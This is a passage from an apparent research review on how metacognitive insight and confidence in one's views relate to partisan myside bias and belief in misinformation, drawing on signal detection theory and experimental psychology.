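*Knowing what I don't know*, by Pummerer, Winter and colleagues, avoided this problem by measuring insight on general knowledge. The study asked 541 people in Germany and 690 in the United States to judge 30 statements on subjects such as geography, literature and sport, and to rate their confidence from 50% (just guessing) to 100%. Participants then said how far they believed several well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a film studio staged the moon landings. None of the 30 statements was related to these theories.

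In both countries, people with lower meta-d′ believed the conspiracy theories more. Among people with the same d′, politics, age and gender, those whose meta-d′ was one standard deviation lower scored about 0.12 standard deviations higher on conspiracy belief. This link is about as weak as the one between confidence in one's views and myside bias. Most participants doubted the theories (average belief was 2.4 out of 7 in Germany and 2.7 in the United States), so the study provides little evidence about committed believers.

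The relationship was less consistent for general suspicion of powerful people and institutions. After the researchers adjusted for knowledge and demographics, low meta-d′ predicted this suspicion in Germany but not in the United States. Suspicious people are sometimes right, so there is less reason to expect them to have poor insight.

In the American sample, the researchers also measured actively open-minded thinking. Once they adjusted for it, the link between meta-d′ and conspiracy belief shrank by more than half and was no longer significant (p = 0.16). People who recognise the limits of their knowledge may also value opposing evidence, or being open to such evidence may teach them where they tend to go wrong. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

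### Is low insight linked to a larger bias?

Belief in conspiracy theories differs from myside bias, and none of these studies reports whether people with lower insight have a larger gap between their thresholds for congruent and incongruent claims. A link is plausible, because people who feel certain of a mistaken judgement have less reason to look at the claim again than people who feel unsure. Fischer and Fleming also describe how confidence makes people give more weight to evidence that confirms a decision they have already made.

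But insight might matter more for discernment than for bias. Actively open-minded thinking overlaps with insight in the conspiracy study, and Hubeny and colleagues found that it predicted truth sensitivity but did not reliably predict myside bias. This is only indirect evidence, because no participant in either study completed both tasks.

A direct test would measure each person's thresholds on a politically balanced set of claims and their M-ratio on a different set, because chance errors can create a relationship when both measures come from the same claims. In the study by Dobbs and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of participants appeared to have better insight than the most accurate quarter, by 0.60 standard deviations. This difference disappeared when the researchers calculated d′ from half of the headlines and the M-ratio from the other half. People who are unlucky on a set of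 headlines get a d′ that is too low, and dividing by it makes their M-ratio too high.

The second set should include both political statements and neutral ones, such as general-knowledge questions. A link between bias and the M-ratio for neutral statements would suggest that biased people are generally poor at sensing their mistakes. If the link appeared only for political statements, politics might be interfering with both people's bias and their ability to sense mistakes. The researchers should also ask how confident people are in their views, and adjust for truth sensitivity and average confidence. They could then see whether confident people are more biased because they fail to notice their errors, or are more biased regardless of how well they notice them.

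Such a study would need a lot of people. Suppose the true correlation between insight and bias is −0.20. The measures of bias used by Hubeny and colleagues had reliabilities of about 0.7. If the M-ratio, which measures insight, had a reliability of only 0.3, the observed correlation would shrink to about −0.09, and the study would need roughly 900 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. A low reliability for insight is realistic, because among the Americans in the 2019 survey, a person's insight into statements they had already come across correlated at only 0.11 with their insight into unfamiliar ones.

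Public data from Dobbs and colleagues, who measured both confidence and thresholds, could give a rough first answer. Their published figures imply an average myside bias of about 0.12, mostly because Republicans accepted pro-Republican headlines more readily than Democrats did. Other researchers could calculate each person's bias from the 64 balanced headlines and their M-ratio from the remaining 76. But all 38 false headlines in the remaining set favour Republicans, so the test would be different for each party, and researchers would have to look for a link between bias and M-ratio within each party separately.

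## Does a lower threshold show bias, or only that some claims seem more plausible?

All the links between confidence and bias described so far depend on treating bias as a gap between two acceptance thresholds. The gap shows that people more readily accept claims that suit their side, but not whether they hold those claims to a lower standard or find them more plausible. Some researchers dispute that the gap is the right thing to measure.

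### Two definitions of partisan bias

Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, looked for partisan bias in how well people told true headlines from false ones. They reasoned that if political loyalty interferes with judgement, people should be worse at this when the headlines suit their side. In pooled data from 14 American studies, people were slightly better at it. People also believed headlines that suited their side more overall, but Pennycook and Rand gave this less weight, because someone who believes more true headlines and equally more false ones is no worse at telling them apart. They concluded that politics is not the main reason people fail to distinguish true news from false.

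Gawronski objected in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News* (2021) that this definition misses the bias. A biased person accepts more of both the true and the false claims that fit their politics, so their discernment need not change. In Pennycook and Rand's own figures, political fit raised overall belief by about 0.70 standardised units, while being more reflective raised discernment by only about 0.45.

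*Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* illustrates the objection with two imaginary people. One accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, whichever side they suit. The other accepts 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones when they are congruent, but only 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones when they are incongruent. The gap between the acceptance rates for true and false claims is always 40 percentage points, so a test of discernment shows no bias in either person, although the second plainly favours one side.

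Pennycook and Rand restated their position in the title of their reply, *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news*. The two sides mostly agree about the data. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a study of statements by politicians, political fit had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief and only about 0.08 on discernment. Discernment is the better measure for studying why people confuse true and false news in general, but only the gap in thresholds can explain why Democrats and Republicans believe different falsehoods. A study of whether confident people favour their own side therefore needs to measure that gap.

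Pennycook and Rand also argued that politics does not trump truth, because people usually believe true headlines that go against their side much more than false ones that suit it. But in a later study of news about Donald Trump, whether a headline suited people's politics affected their ratings 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as whether it was true, according to PsyPost's *Troubling study shows politics can trump truth to a surprising degree*. Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of headlines, since absurd falsehoods increase the apparent effect of truth and bitterly partisan stories that of politics.

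Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* adds that the people most confident in their own side's objectivity were the most biased. This is another kind of confidence, and the finding fits either explanation of the gap. People who trust their side's sources may hold its claims to a lower standard, or may just find them more plausible.

### Does bias mainly make people reject truths?

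*Debunking Three Myths* bases its case that gullibility is the smaller problem partly on a meta-analysis of 193,282 people from 40 countries, which found more scepticism about incongruent truths than gullibility about congruent falsehoods. But this imbalance could come from general caution instead of partisan bias. If b is a person's myside bias, c̄ is the average of their two thresholds and d′ is the same for both kinds of claim, then:

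share of incongruent truths rejected = Φ(b/2 − d′/2 + c̄)

share of congruent falsehoods accepted = Φ(b/2 − d′/2 − c̄)

The bias b enters both formulas in the same way. Only c̄ makes the two shares differ.

In the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, bias averaged 0.66, d′ 0.52 and the overall threshold 0.38. A person with these scores would reject 67% of incongruent truths and accept 38% of congruent falsehoods. Without bias, the same person would reject 55% of truths and accept 26% of falsehoods. Bias therefore raises the first error rate by about 13 percentage points and the second by about 12.

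People reject truths more often than they believe falsehoods, but bias contributes about equally to both errors. People may be cautious partly because being asked whether a headline is true makes them suspicious. In daily life, where most of what people hear is true, their overall threshold may be lower. If it fell below zero, believing congruent falsehoods would become the more common error. Confident people's extra bias should also add about equally to both errors, unless they are more cautious or more trusting than others.

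### One measure, two possible causes

Suppose that false claims have an average plausibility of −d/2 and true claims an average of d/2, and that a person accepts any claim above a cut-off k. Now suppose that every congruent claim, true or false, seems more plausible by an amount δ. For congruent claims:

hit rate = Φ(d/2 + δ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d/2 + δ − k)

Putting these rates into the formulas for truth sensitivity and threshold gives:

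d′ = d

c = k − δ

The measured threshold falls by δ and d′ stays the same, even though the person has not moved the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off by δ would have produced the same answers.

| Person | How they treat congruent claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Lowers the cut-off by 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sam | Keeps the cut-off at 0, but every claim seems 0.5 more plausible | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

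Myside bias, as researchers calculate it, is the sum of both effects:

myside bias = (k for incongruent claims − k for congruent claims) + (δ for congruent claims − δ for incongruent claims)

A link between confidence and measured bias could mean that confident people apply a double standard, as Rosa does, or that their own side's claims seem especially plausible to them, as they do to Sam. The bias measure is a single number, so it cannot separate these two explanations. Sam may still be unfair, because wishful thinking could also make a claim seem plausible, but he does not demand less of his own side, even unconsciously.

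Researchers who study perception have made the same mistake of reading every change in c as a change in the cut-off. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015), Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed why this is a mistake, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. They simulated ten observers who each judged 1,000 lines, either 5 or 7 centimetres long. The tails changed how long the lines looked by 13%, while the cut-off for calling a line "long" stayed at 6 centimetres. The illusion changed c and had no detectable effect on d′. Moving the cut-off while keeping the lines' appearance constant produced similar results.

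Witt and colleagues describe one situation in which the two causes can be told apart. If an observer has to detect whether a signal is present, an illusion that affects only the signal changes d′. But political fit affects true and false claims alike, so misinformation tests can't distinguish the causes this way.

Batailler and colleagues noted that seeing a headline before could either lower people's threshold for judging it true or make it seem truer. The same ambiguity applies to headlines that suit people's politics. People are slightly better at telling true from false among congruent claims, which is a small clue that plausibility plays some part. A lower threshold alone would leave d′ unchanged in this model, while knowing more about one's own side's news could make its true stories seem especially plausible. But this is little evidence about what causes the much larger shift that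 true and false claims share.

### Which experiments could separate the causes?

A researcher can remove the cut-off by showing people a true story and a false one and asking which is true, so that people only have to compare the two. Charles Angelucci, Michel Gutmann and Andrea Prat used this method in a study whose abstract Nieman Lab reprinted. People were 4% more likely to choose the true story if it favoured their party, and 11% more likely in the days before the 2020 presidential election.

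This suggests that congruent stories do seem more plausible, although people who cannot decide may also pick their own side. The effect is smaller than expected if plausibility explained the whole gap in thresholds. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a bias of 1 that comes entirely from plausibility would pick a true story over a politically neutral false one 86% of the time if the true story suited their side and 64% of the time if it didn't. This comparison is only rough, however, because the studies used different stories.

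Paying people for correct answers should discourage them from knowingly applying a double standard. In earlier experiments with published statistics and debunked headlines, payments often reduced partisan bias considerably. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that payments would have less effect on judgements of unfamiliar claims. They asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives to judge 20 politically sensitive statements, and partisan belief persisted despite the payments. People therefore seem sincere when they say they believe unfamiliar claims that suit them. That favours the plausibility explanation, but payments can't remove a double standard that people don't realise they have.

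Payments can also change people's answers without changing how things seem to them. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026) describes someone who has to report faint lights and then learns that each missed light will cost money. This person would report more lights, but two-thirds of the consciousness researchers who considered the example did not think the person would see more.

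Another method is to change how many of the claims are true. *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance* (2025) created a bias in perception this way, by showing people consonants and vowels in a ratio of 80 to 20. In *Would I lie to you?*, people judged political statements from sets that were either half false or mostly false, and they believed the false statements more when only half the set was false. A better test of partisan bias, which nobody appears to have tried, would tell people that half of each side's claims are true. If the gap in thresholds then shrank, the original gap would have come partly from an assumption that one's own side is right more often.

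Asking people to rate a claim's plausibility, instead of calling it true or false, may not solve the problem, because ratings have cut-offs too. When the psychologist Philip Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he had to lower his average essay mark from about 70% to 62% to match British practice, although he thought no less of the essays. Roozenbeek and colleagues raised the related problem that people who rate a headline may first decide whether it is true and then report how sure they are.

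Response times may be more useful. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary for "true" or a boundary for "false". A person who leans towards one answer from the outset starts closer to its boundary, which affects quick answers most. A person who interprets the evidence in a biased way moves towards one boundary faster, which affects slow answers too. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* used such a model to distinguish these two effects in people judging whether they were in a desirable situation. Researchers have also applied drift-diffusion models to decisions about news headlines, but mainly to study how much people deliberate.

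Without a full model, time limits give only ambiguous evidence. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, political fit shifted people's answers by 0.21, and time pressure changed this effect by 0.00 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.08). If people lean towards accepting politically congruent claims before they weigh any evidence, that fixed lean should matter more when they have less time to gather evidence. If they interpret the evidence in a biased way, that bias should matter less under time pressure. The study found neither change, but it could have missed a small one, or the two could have cancelled out.

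### Why confidence in an answer cannot predict bias independently

Bias changes how far each claim is from the threshold, which changes how confident people feel about their answers. Their average confidence across answers is therefore an unreliable test of whether biased people are more confident.

Suppose a person with a d′ of 1 is highly confident whenever a claim's plausibility is more than 1 from their threshold. If their threshold is always 0, they will be highly confident in 38% of their answers. If their thresholds are −0.5 for congruent claims and +0.5 for incongruent ones, the figure rises to 42%. They are then highly confident about 52% of the congruent truths and incongruent falsehoods, but only 32% of the other claims. The same would happen if their thresholds stayed at 0 and the claims' plausibility shifted instead.

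Bias therefore raises average judgement confidence by itself. In a large enough study, bias and judgement confidence could correlate even if being confident never made anyone biased. Researchers can avoid this circularity by asking about confidence before showing the headlines, as Gawronski and colleagues apparently did with confidence in one's views, or by measuring judgement confidence on unrelated neutral statements.

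### Could measurement create the link, or hide it?

People who use a rating scale differently can seem to differ in bias. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) calculated average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale for true and false headlines one standard deviation apart in plausibility. True headlines average 1.00 points higher than false ones for someone who uses the whole scale evenly, but 2.18 points higher for someone equally discerning who mostly chooses 1 or 7.

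The same arithmetic applies if the two groups are congruent and incongruent claims. Confident people probably choose extreme ratings more often, so they would look more biased even if they were not. Lyons and colleagues had people judge claims about Brett Kavanaugh on a four-point scale, so this could explain some of the wider partisan gap they found among those with high self-ratings. It can't explain the results of Gawronski and colleagues, whose participants could only answer true or false.

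Higham and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. To draw one, a researcher treats each point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone with perfect discernment. In their examples, different uses of the scale changed the area by at most 0.019. A researcher could measure bias in the same way by plotting congruent against incongruent claims.

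ROC curves can also show whether true and false claims vary equally in plausibility, as the usual formulas assume. If true claims were 1.25 times as spread out as false ones, d′ would rise by 0.2 for every unit by which a person raised their threshold, so cautious people would look more discerning than they were. Measured bias would be 90% of its real size for everyone, which would leave its correlation with confidence unchanged. That correlation could be distorted only if the spreads differed between confident and unconfident people. Researchers can check for this if they collect confidence ratings, but not if they collect only a single true-or-false answer per claim. Maniscalco and Lau describe a version of the model for unequal spreads in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*.

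An unsteady threshold is a more serious concern. *Decision noise* (2008) showed that random variation in a person's threshold can mask real shifts in it. If unsure people's thresholds varied from claim to claim as much as the claims do, their measured bias would be 71% of its real size. They would seem less biased than confident people even if they weren't. But their d′ would shrink by the same proportion, and Gawronski and colleagues found no clear link between confidence in one's views and d′. Unsteady thresholds are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

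Corrections for rates of 0% and 100% would tend to hide a link between confidence and bias. With 15 headlines in each group, a person who accepts every congruent claim and rejects every incongruent one gets a bias of 3.67, however biased they really are. Smaller distortions are more common. For example, someone who would accept only 1% of incongruent falsehoods will usually accept none of 15, which the correction records as 3.3%. If the most confident people reach these limits more often, the test underestimates their bias. A single statistical model of everyone's answers avoids these corrections. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a 2024 meta-analysis, used such a model for 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people.

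Random error would also weaken the link. Myside bias is the difference between two thresholds, so it contains the error in both, while subtracting them removes much of what they share. If each threshold had a reliability of 0.90 and the two had a correlation of 0.60, their difference would have a reliability of:

(0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

This matches the reliability of the bias scores in the political study by Hubeny and colleagues. If the measure used by Gawronski and colleagues was about as reliable, correcting for its measurement error would raise the simple correlation between confidence and bias from 0.11 to about 0.13. If the single question about confidence had a reliability of 0.60, correcting for that too would raise the correlation to about 0.16. The true correlation may therefore be stronger than the published one, but still weak.

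The choice of headlines could raise or lower a person's bias score. If a study's pro-Republican headlines are more plausible than its pro-Democrat ones by 0.3, every Republican's bias score will be 0.3 too high and every Democrat's 0.3 too low. These errors cancel out in the average for a balanced sample but remain in each person's score. This might be why Batailler and colleagues found more bias among Republicans than among Democrats.

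If bias scores have a standard deviation of 0.70, as in the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, this imbalance would by itself create a correlation of 0.43 between party and bias. If Republicans were more confident, confidence would then seem to predict bias, while if Democrats were more confident, the imbalance would hide part of any real link. For the imbalance to produce the whole correlation of 0.11 between confidence and bias, party and confidence would need to correlate at about 0.26. Researchers can prevent this distortion by adjusting for party, or by choosing headlines that people with no party preference find equally plausible.

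Some researchers deliberately choose headlines that divide Republicans and Democrats. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* used 16 that had produced a sizeable gap between the parties in an earlier test. Such headlines make it easier to see whether something reduces bias, but they exaggerate how biased people are about ordinary news. They might also make a link between confidence and bias easier to detect, if confident people differ from others mainly on the most divisive stories.

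## Is the bias of confident people rational, or does it protect an identity?

Much of the bias of confident people could be rational. Someone who is sure of a view has reason to think that claims fitting it are more likely to be true, and a small difference in prior probability can justify a bias of the size researchers usually find. But people also favour claims about a group after a bogus quiz has assigned them to it, when they have no such reason to think the claims are true, so some of the bias may protect an identity. A third possibility is that confidence distorts how people weigh new evidence, whatever their priors or loyalties.

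### How much bias can prior beliefs justify?

Suppose that true claims have an average plausibility of d′/2 and false ones an average of −d′/2, and that a person initially gives a claim a probability p of being true. If the claim then seems plausible to degree x, the bell curve for true claims is e^(d′x) times as high at that point as the curve for false claims. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds:

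odds that the claim is true = p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x)

If believing a falsehood is exactly as bad as rejecting a truth, the best policy is to accept the claim whenever these odds are better than even. Setting them equal to 1 and solving for x gives the ideal threshold:

c* = −ln[p/(1 − p)] / d′

The ideal threshold is 0 when p is 0.5, below 0 for claims that are probably true, and above 0 for claims that are probably false.

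Confidence in one's views affects p. Suppose that a certain kind of congruent claim is 70% likely to be true if a person's view is right and 30% likely if it is wrong. For someone who gives their view a probability q of being right:

p = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

Incongruent claims have a probability of 1 − p. The table shows the ideal thresholds for a person with a d′ of 1.

| Confidence in the view | p, congruent | p, incongruent | c*, congruent | c*, incongruent | Ideal myside bias |
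|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.16 | +0.16 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.34 | −0.66 | +0.66 | 1.33 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.85 | +0.85 | 1.69 |

The person who is 90% sure should therefore be about four times as biased as the one who is 60% sure. Neither has a double standard, because both accept any claim that is more likely true than false. Even total certainty does not justify dismissing every unwelcome claim, because a correct view is compatible with some inconvenient facts.

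Real people may be less biased than this reasoning allows. In the political study of personality traits by Hubeny and colleagues, d′ averaged 0.52, and the average thresholds were about 0.05 for congruent headlines and 0.71 for incongruent ones. Those thresholds are ideal for someone who thinks that 49% of the congruent headlines and 41% of the incongruent ones are true. With the 70% and 30% figures above, a person would need to be only about 61% sure of their views to expect a gap that large between the two kinds of headline. The 70% and 30% figures are invented, and the averages hide differences between people, but the size of the bias alone does not prove that people are irrational.

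The ideal bias also depends on d′. A person who is good at judging claims on their merits needs a prior less, so doubling d′ to 2 would halve every threshold in the table, and the ideal bias for the person who is 90% sure would fall to 0.66.

### When is a prior a bad excuse?

The calculation shows that a person's judgements are consistent with their confidence, but not that the confidence is justified. Suppose the person who is 90% sure uses the ideal thresholds from the table. They will judge 74% of claims correctly if their view is right but only 57% if it is wrong, compared with 69% for someone with no bias. The bias therefore improves their accuracy on average only if views they hold this firmly are right more than about 70% of the time.

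On a contested question, many people must fail this test. If two equally large camps disagree about a yes-or-no question and everyone is 90% sure, half of them are wrong. Each person's bias follows sensibly from what they believe, but together they will judge about 66% of claims correctly, which is worse than if nobody had used their prior.

A person can also make a mistake after judging the claim, by counting that judgment as support for the view it was based on. Suppose someone who is 90% sure of a view reads an incongruent headline that contains no clue about whether it is true. Rejecting the headline is reasonable, since its prior probability is only 34%. But because the rejection is based entirely on the view, the person should remain 90% sure.

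If they instead remember the headline as one more falsehood from the other side, their confidence will rise even though they have learned nothing. Incongruent claims are false 70% of the time if the view is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong, so a headline known to be false would raise the odds on the view from 9:1 to 21:1. The person would be 95% sure after one such headline and 99% sure after three. This double counting would produce a link between confidence and bias in which bias raises confidence.

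Philosophers call an extreme version of this mistake the dogmatism paradox. Saul Kripke presented it in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version in his book *Thought* the following year. If I know that something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading. It seems sensible to ignore evidence that I know to be misleading. So once I know something, it seems I should ignore all future evidence against it, which is absurd.

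Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I may know today that a friend is honest, but if I see convincing evidence of fraud tomorrow, I will no longer know it, so I won't be entitled to call the evidence misleading. In terms of probability, a person who is 90% sure can discount a surprising report but must also become a little less sure. Only someone who is 100% sure has no need to become less sure, which is a good reason not to be 100% sure of a political opinion.

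In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Thomas Kelly partly defends people who become more confident after reading mixed evidence. Unlike Kripke's dogmatist, who ignores opposing evidence, real people often examine it more closely than evidence they like. They look for flaws and other explanations, and sometimes find them. A real flaw then becomes part of their evidence, and they may be right to give the opposing study less weight. Kelly holds that the order in which people acquire evidence should not affect what they are entitled to conclude from it. But the order does affect which studies they examine closely, so two people who have read the same studies can end up with different evidence.

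The students in Taber and Lodge's experiments behaved much as Kelly describes, spending longer on arguments they disliked and mostly criticising them. However, someone who knows they search for flaws on only one side should suspect they have missed flaws on the other. Kelly's defence also fits headlines less well than arguments, because a one-sentence claim offers little to criticise and extra time to think did not detectably change people's bias.

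### Why priors are hard to tell from motives

Motives can enter the same calculation through the cost of errors. If the two kinds of error are not equally bad, the ideal threshold becomes:

c* = (ln[cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss] − ln[p/(1 − p)]) / d′

Suppose a person with a d′ of 1 has no opinion about which side's claims are more often true, so p is always 0.5. For them, believing an incongruent falsehood feels 1.94 times as bad as rejecting an incongruent truth, and the reverse holds for congruent claims. Their ideal bias is 1.33, the same as for the person who is 90% sure of their view and has no such feelings, so researchers can't tell the two apart from any analysis of hits and false alarms.

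Researchers have usually tried to isolate motives by changing one detail of what people read. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two most common ways often fail. In the first, which they call Outcome Switching, everyone reads about the same research methods, but some people learn that the study reached a conclusion they like and others one they dislike. In the second, Party Cues, everyone reads the same information, but the researchers attribute it to different political sources.

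Both designs assume that the change affects people's reasoning only through what they want to believe. Tappin and colleagues point out that it usually alters other things too. If a study concludes that a familiar drug is poisonous, a sensible reader will suspect a laboratory error, even if the methods look fine and the reader has no stake in the answer. A person who doubts that gun control works can react the same way to a study showing that it does. People may also trust their own party's politicians because they think those politicians have been right more often, so a party label changes how reliable the information seems.

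The usual headline experiments have the same problem, since Democrats and Republicans differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties. In a dispute with Pennycook and Rand over how to define partisan bias, Gawronski conceded that purely cognitive processes could explain why people more readily believe headlines that fit their politics. Randomly assigning people to a thinking task or a time limit does not solve the problem, because they bring both their priors and their motives to the experiment.

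### The case for identity protection

The motivational account is strongest where being wrong does a person little harm but disagreeing with friends does them a lot. One voter's opinion about fracking has almost no influence on energy policy, but it may affect how that voter's friends and colleagues treat them. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, uses these group ties to explain why people polarise over subjects such as climate change, nuclear power and the HPV vaccine. On this account, few people define themselves by an ideology, but their political outlook is a reasonable guide to which groups matter to them, because the people they have ties with tend to share their values.

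Identity protection may also explain why bias is so similar across different subjects and why good reasoners show as much of it as poor ones. A skilled reasoner who mainly wanted the truth should rely less on politics, but one who wanted to stay in good standing with a group would have no reason to.

Pereira, Harris and Van Bavel (2023), in *Identity concerns drive belief*, compared three explanations of why people believe political news. People might be more likely to believe news that supports their values, fits stereotypes they already hold, or reflects well on their own party and badly on the other. They favoured the last, identity-based explanation. But their participants were real partisans, who may also have reasons, good or bad, to expect news that favours their party to be true.

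Values and group loyalty are also hard to separate in a country with two parties. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* notes that party and political values are highly correlated in the United States, where much of the research has been done. In countries with several parties, people with similar values often support different parties, so researchers can more easily tell whether someone is defending a group or a principle.

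Protecting an identity doesn't always harm a person's understanding of the world. Flores, in *Identity-protective reasoning*, argues that it can help people resist the views of a dominant elite. For instance, someone whose society regards them as shameful may be right to reject this opinion, even if almost everyone they meet shares it. They do so to protect themselves, but they may also end up with a more accurate belief. Such cases don't make it sensible to reject a true headline about unemployment, but they show that reasoning can protect an identity and still be rational.

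### What happens when researchers assign the identity?

One way to separate loyalty from prior knowledge is to give people a new loyalty. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, did this in two experiments with 1,411 American adults from Prolific. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants took a fake personality test, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements that favoured one country or the other, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

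People had lower thresholds for judging statements true when the statements suited their team. Because people were assigned to teams at random, the teams knew equally much about the two countries on average, so prior knowledge can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that an identity can cause a bias in judging truth, and the experiment avoids the main problem that Tappin and colleagues identified in earlier designs.

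The result does not rule out priors altogether, because the label could have changed them. A person who has just been told that they have a Spanish personality may think more highly of Spain, and so find it more likely that Spain has won many Nobel Prizes. Even a tiny change in priors could produce a bias. If d′ were 0.5, a person would show a bias of 0.16 merely by thinking that statements favouring their team were 51% likely to be true and the others 49%. A test of knowledge about Spain and Greece would be very unlikely to detect such a small difference.

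But a prior that changes in this way is hard to defend as rational, because the result of a personality quiz is not evidence about how many Nobel Prizes a country has won. If people move from 50% to 51% because they like being associated with Spain, the motive biases their judgment by changing their prior, and the two accounts describe different stages of one process. The experiments are therefore good evidence that justified prior beliefs don't explain all of the bias, even if they don't show whether people lower their standards or find the claims more plausible.

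Some participants may also have treated the teams as a game. Stein and colleagues distinguish sincere belief from "cheerleading", in which people endorse a claim they know is false but would like to be true. They found that paying for accuracy did not remove real partisans' bias in judging unfamiliar claims, but it could have more effect on people who joined their team only a few minutes earlier.

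The experiments do not show whether confidence makes people more biased, and the paper's abstract reports no measure of confidence. But few participants can have had firm views on the merits of Spain and Greece, so bias evidently does not require much confidence. This fits the earlier estimate that people who were not at all confident in their views would still have more than a third of the average political bias. The simplest version of the prior account can't easily explain that remaining bias. However, a new loyalty to Spain probably differs from a loyalty formed over twenty years of voting for a party. Long-standing partisans have had time to develop stronger loyalties and firmer beliefs, and either could increase their bias further.

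### Does confidence distort new evidence?

Confidence might create a bias even when people have no group to defend. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) tested this with clouds of moving dots. Participants decided whether the dots were mostly moving left or right, rated their confidence, and then saw a second cloud before giving a final answer. The second cloud always moved in the same direction as the first, giving people who had made a mistake a chance to correct it. The researchers paid a bonus for accurate answers and accurate confidence ratings, and participants had no reason to prefer either direction.

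To raise confidence without improving accuracy, the researchers increased the share of dots moving in the wrong direction from 5% to 15% and added enough dots moving in the right direction to keep the task equally difficult. In the first experiment, with 28 people, this raised average confidence by about 2.4 percentage points and barely changed accuracy. People whose confidence rose more became less likely to change their minds (a correlation of −0.69). Two more experiments, with 23 and 25 people, found the same relationship.

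Being slow to change a confident answer can be rational, because people are usually more confident when they saw better evidence in the first cloud. Rollwage and colleagues therefore fitted a drift-diffusion model to response times in the second experiment. Confident people started closer to the answer they had already given, which might just reflect the evidence they had seen. But they also gathered new evidence faster when it agreed with their answer and more slowly when it did not, which is a bias because the second cloud was equally informative in both cases.

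In the third experiment, the researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active brain cells produce. They trained a computer program to predict whether a person would answer left or right from brain activity during the first cloud, then used it to track how the evidence built up during the second. After confident decisions, brain activity responded strongly to evidence that confirmed the first answer and hardly at all to evidence against it.

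Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, expressed this idea as a formula. A Bayesian adds the logarithm of the odds from new evidence to the logarithm of the odds they already had. A person with a confidence-weighted bias first multiplies the new evidence by a factor:

factor for confirming evidence = 1 + b(2 × confidence − 1)

factor for disconfirming evidence = 1 − b(2 × confidence − 1)

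Here b is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens when b is 1 and someone receives evidence that favours one answer by 3 to 1.

| Initial confidence | New evidence | Bayesian's new confidence | With confidence-weighted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Confirms | 82% | 85% |
| 60% | Contradicts | 33% | 38% |
| 90% | Confirms | 96% | 98% |
| 90% | Contradicts | 75% | 88% |

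A person who starts at 60% hardly differs from a Bayesian, but one who starts at 90% barely becomes less sure after the opposing evidence, when they should become much less sure. In this account, confidence legitimately sets the prior, but it also leads people to give opposing evidence less weight than it deserves.

Later studies suggest a more complicated process. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (2025) found that the brain precisely encoded evidence against an earlier choice, but that this evidence contributed less to people's final estimates. The brain may therefore register opposing evidence accurately but leave it largely unused, in which case deliberate effort might recover it. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (Boldt, Sun and Desender, 2025) reanalysed nine datasets from 176 people who judged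 the average colour of eight shapes. When judging their confidence, these people gave too much weight to the shapes that conflicted with their choice. Forming confidence is a different step from using new evidence afterwards, so the two findings are compatible, but the second shows that people do not ignore conflicting evidence at every stage.

Judging moving dots is also very different from judging political claims. The experiments measured confidence in a decision made seconds earlier, which is judgement confidence rather than confidence in one's views. Fischer and Fleming nevertheless think that the same mechanism operates in political debates. They cite a study in which climate sceptics had poorer insight into their performance on an unrelated perceptual task and were less likely to change their beliefs when they read evidence against those beliefs. But Fischer and Fleming add that most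 effects of this kind are small.

In *Contested science*, Said, Fischer and Anders (2021) addressed the question more directly by having 354 Americans read short summaries of research on climate change and nanotechnology. After each summary, participants rated from memory, on a new page, which conclusion the research supported and how confident they were in that rating. This task is useful because a prior belief about climate change is a good reason to doubt a study but not to misreport its conclusion. People who could better judge how well they had interpreted the summaries were less likely to polarise, meaning to become more extreme in the direction they already favoured. However, only about 12% of people polarised over climate change and 9% over nanotechnology, and the study did not test whether confident people had a lower threshold for accepting claims that matched their beliefs.

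### Can such a bias be useful?

Rollwage and Fleming used computer simulations to test whether a confidence-weighted bias always makes people less accurate. Each simulated person received a noisy piece of evidence, made an initial decision, and then received a second piece before deciding again. The researchers ran 200,000 trials for each combination of strong and weak evidence.

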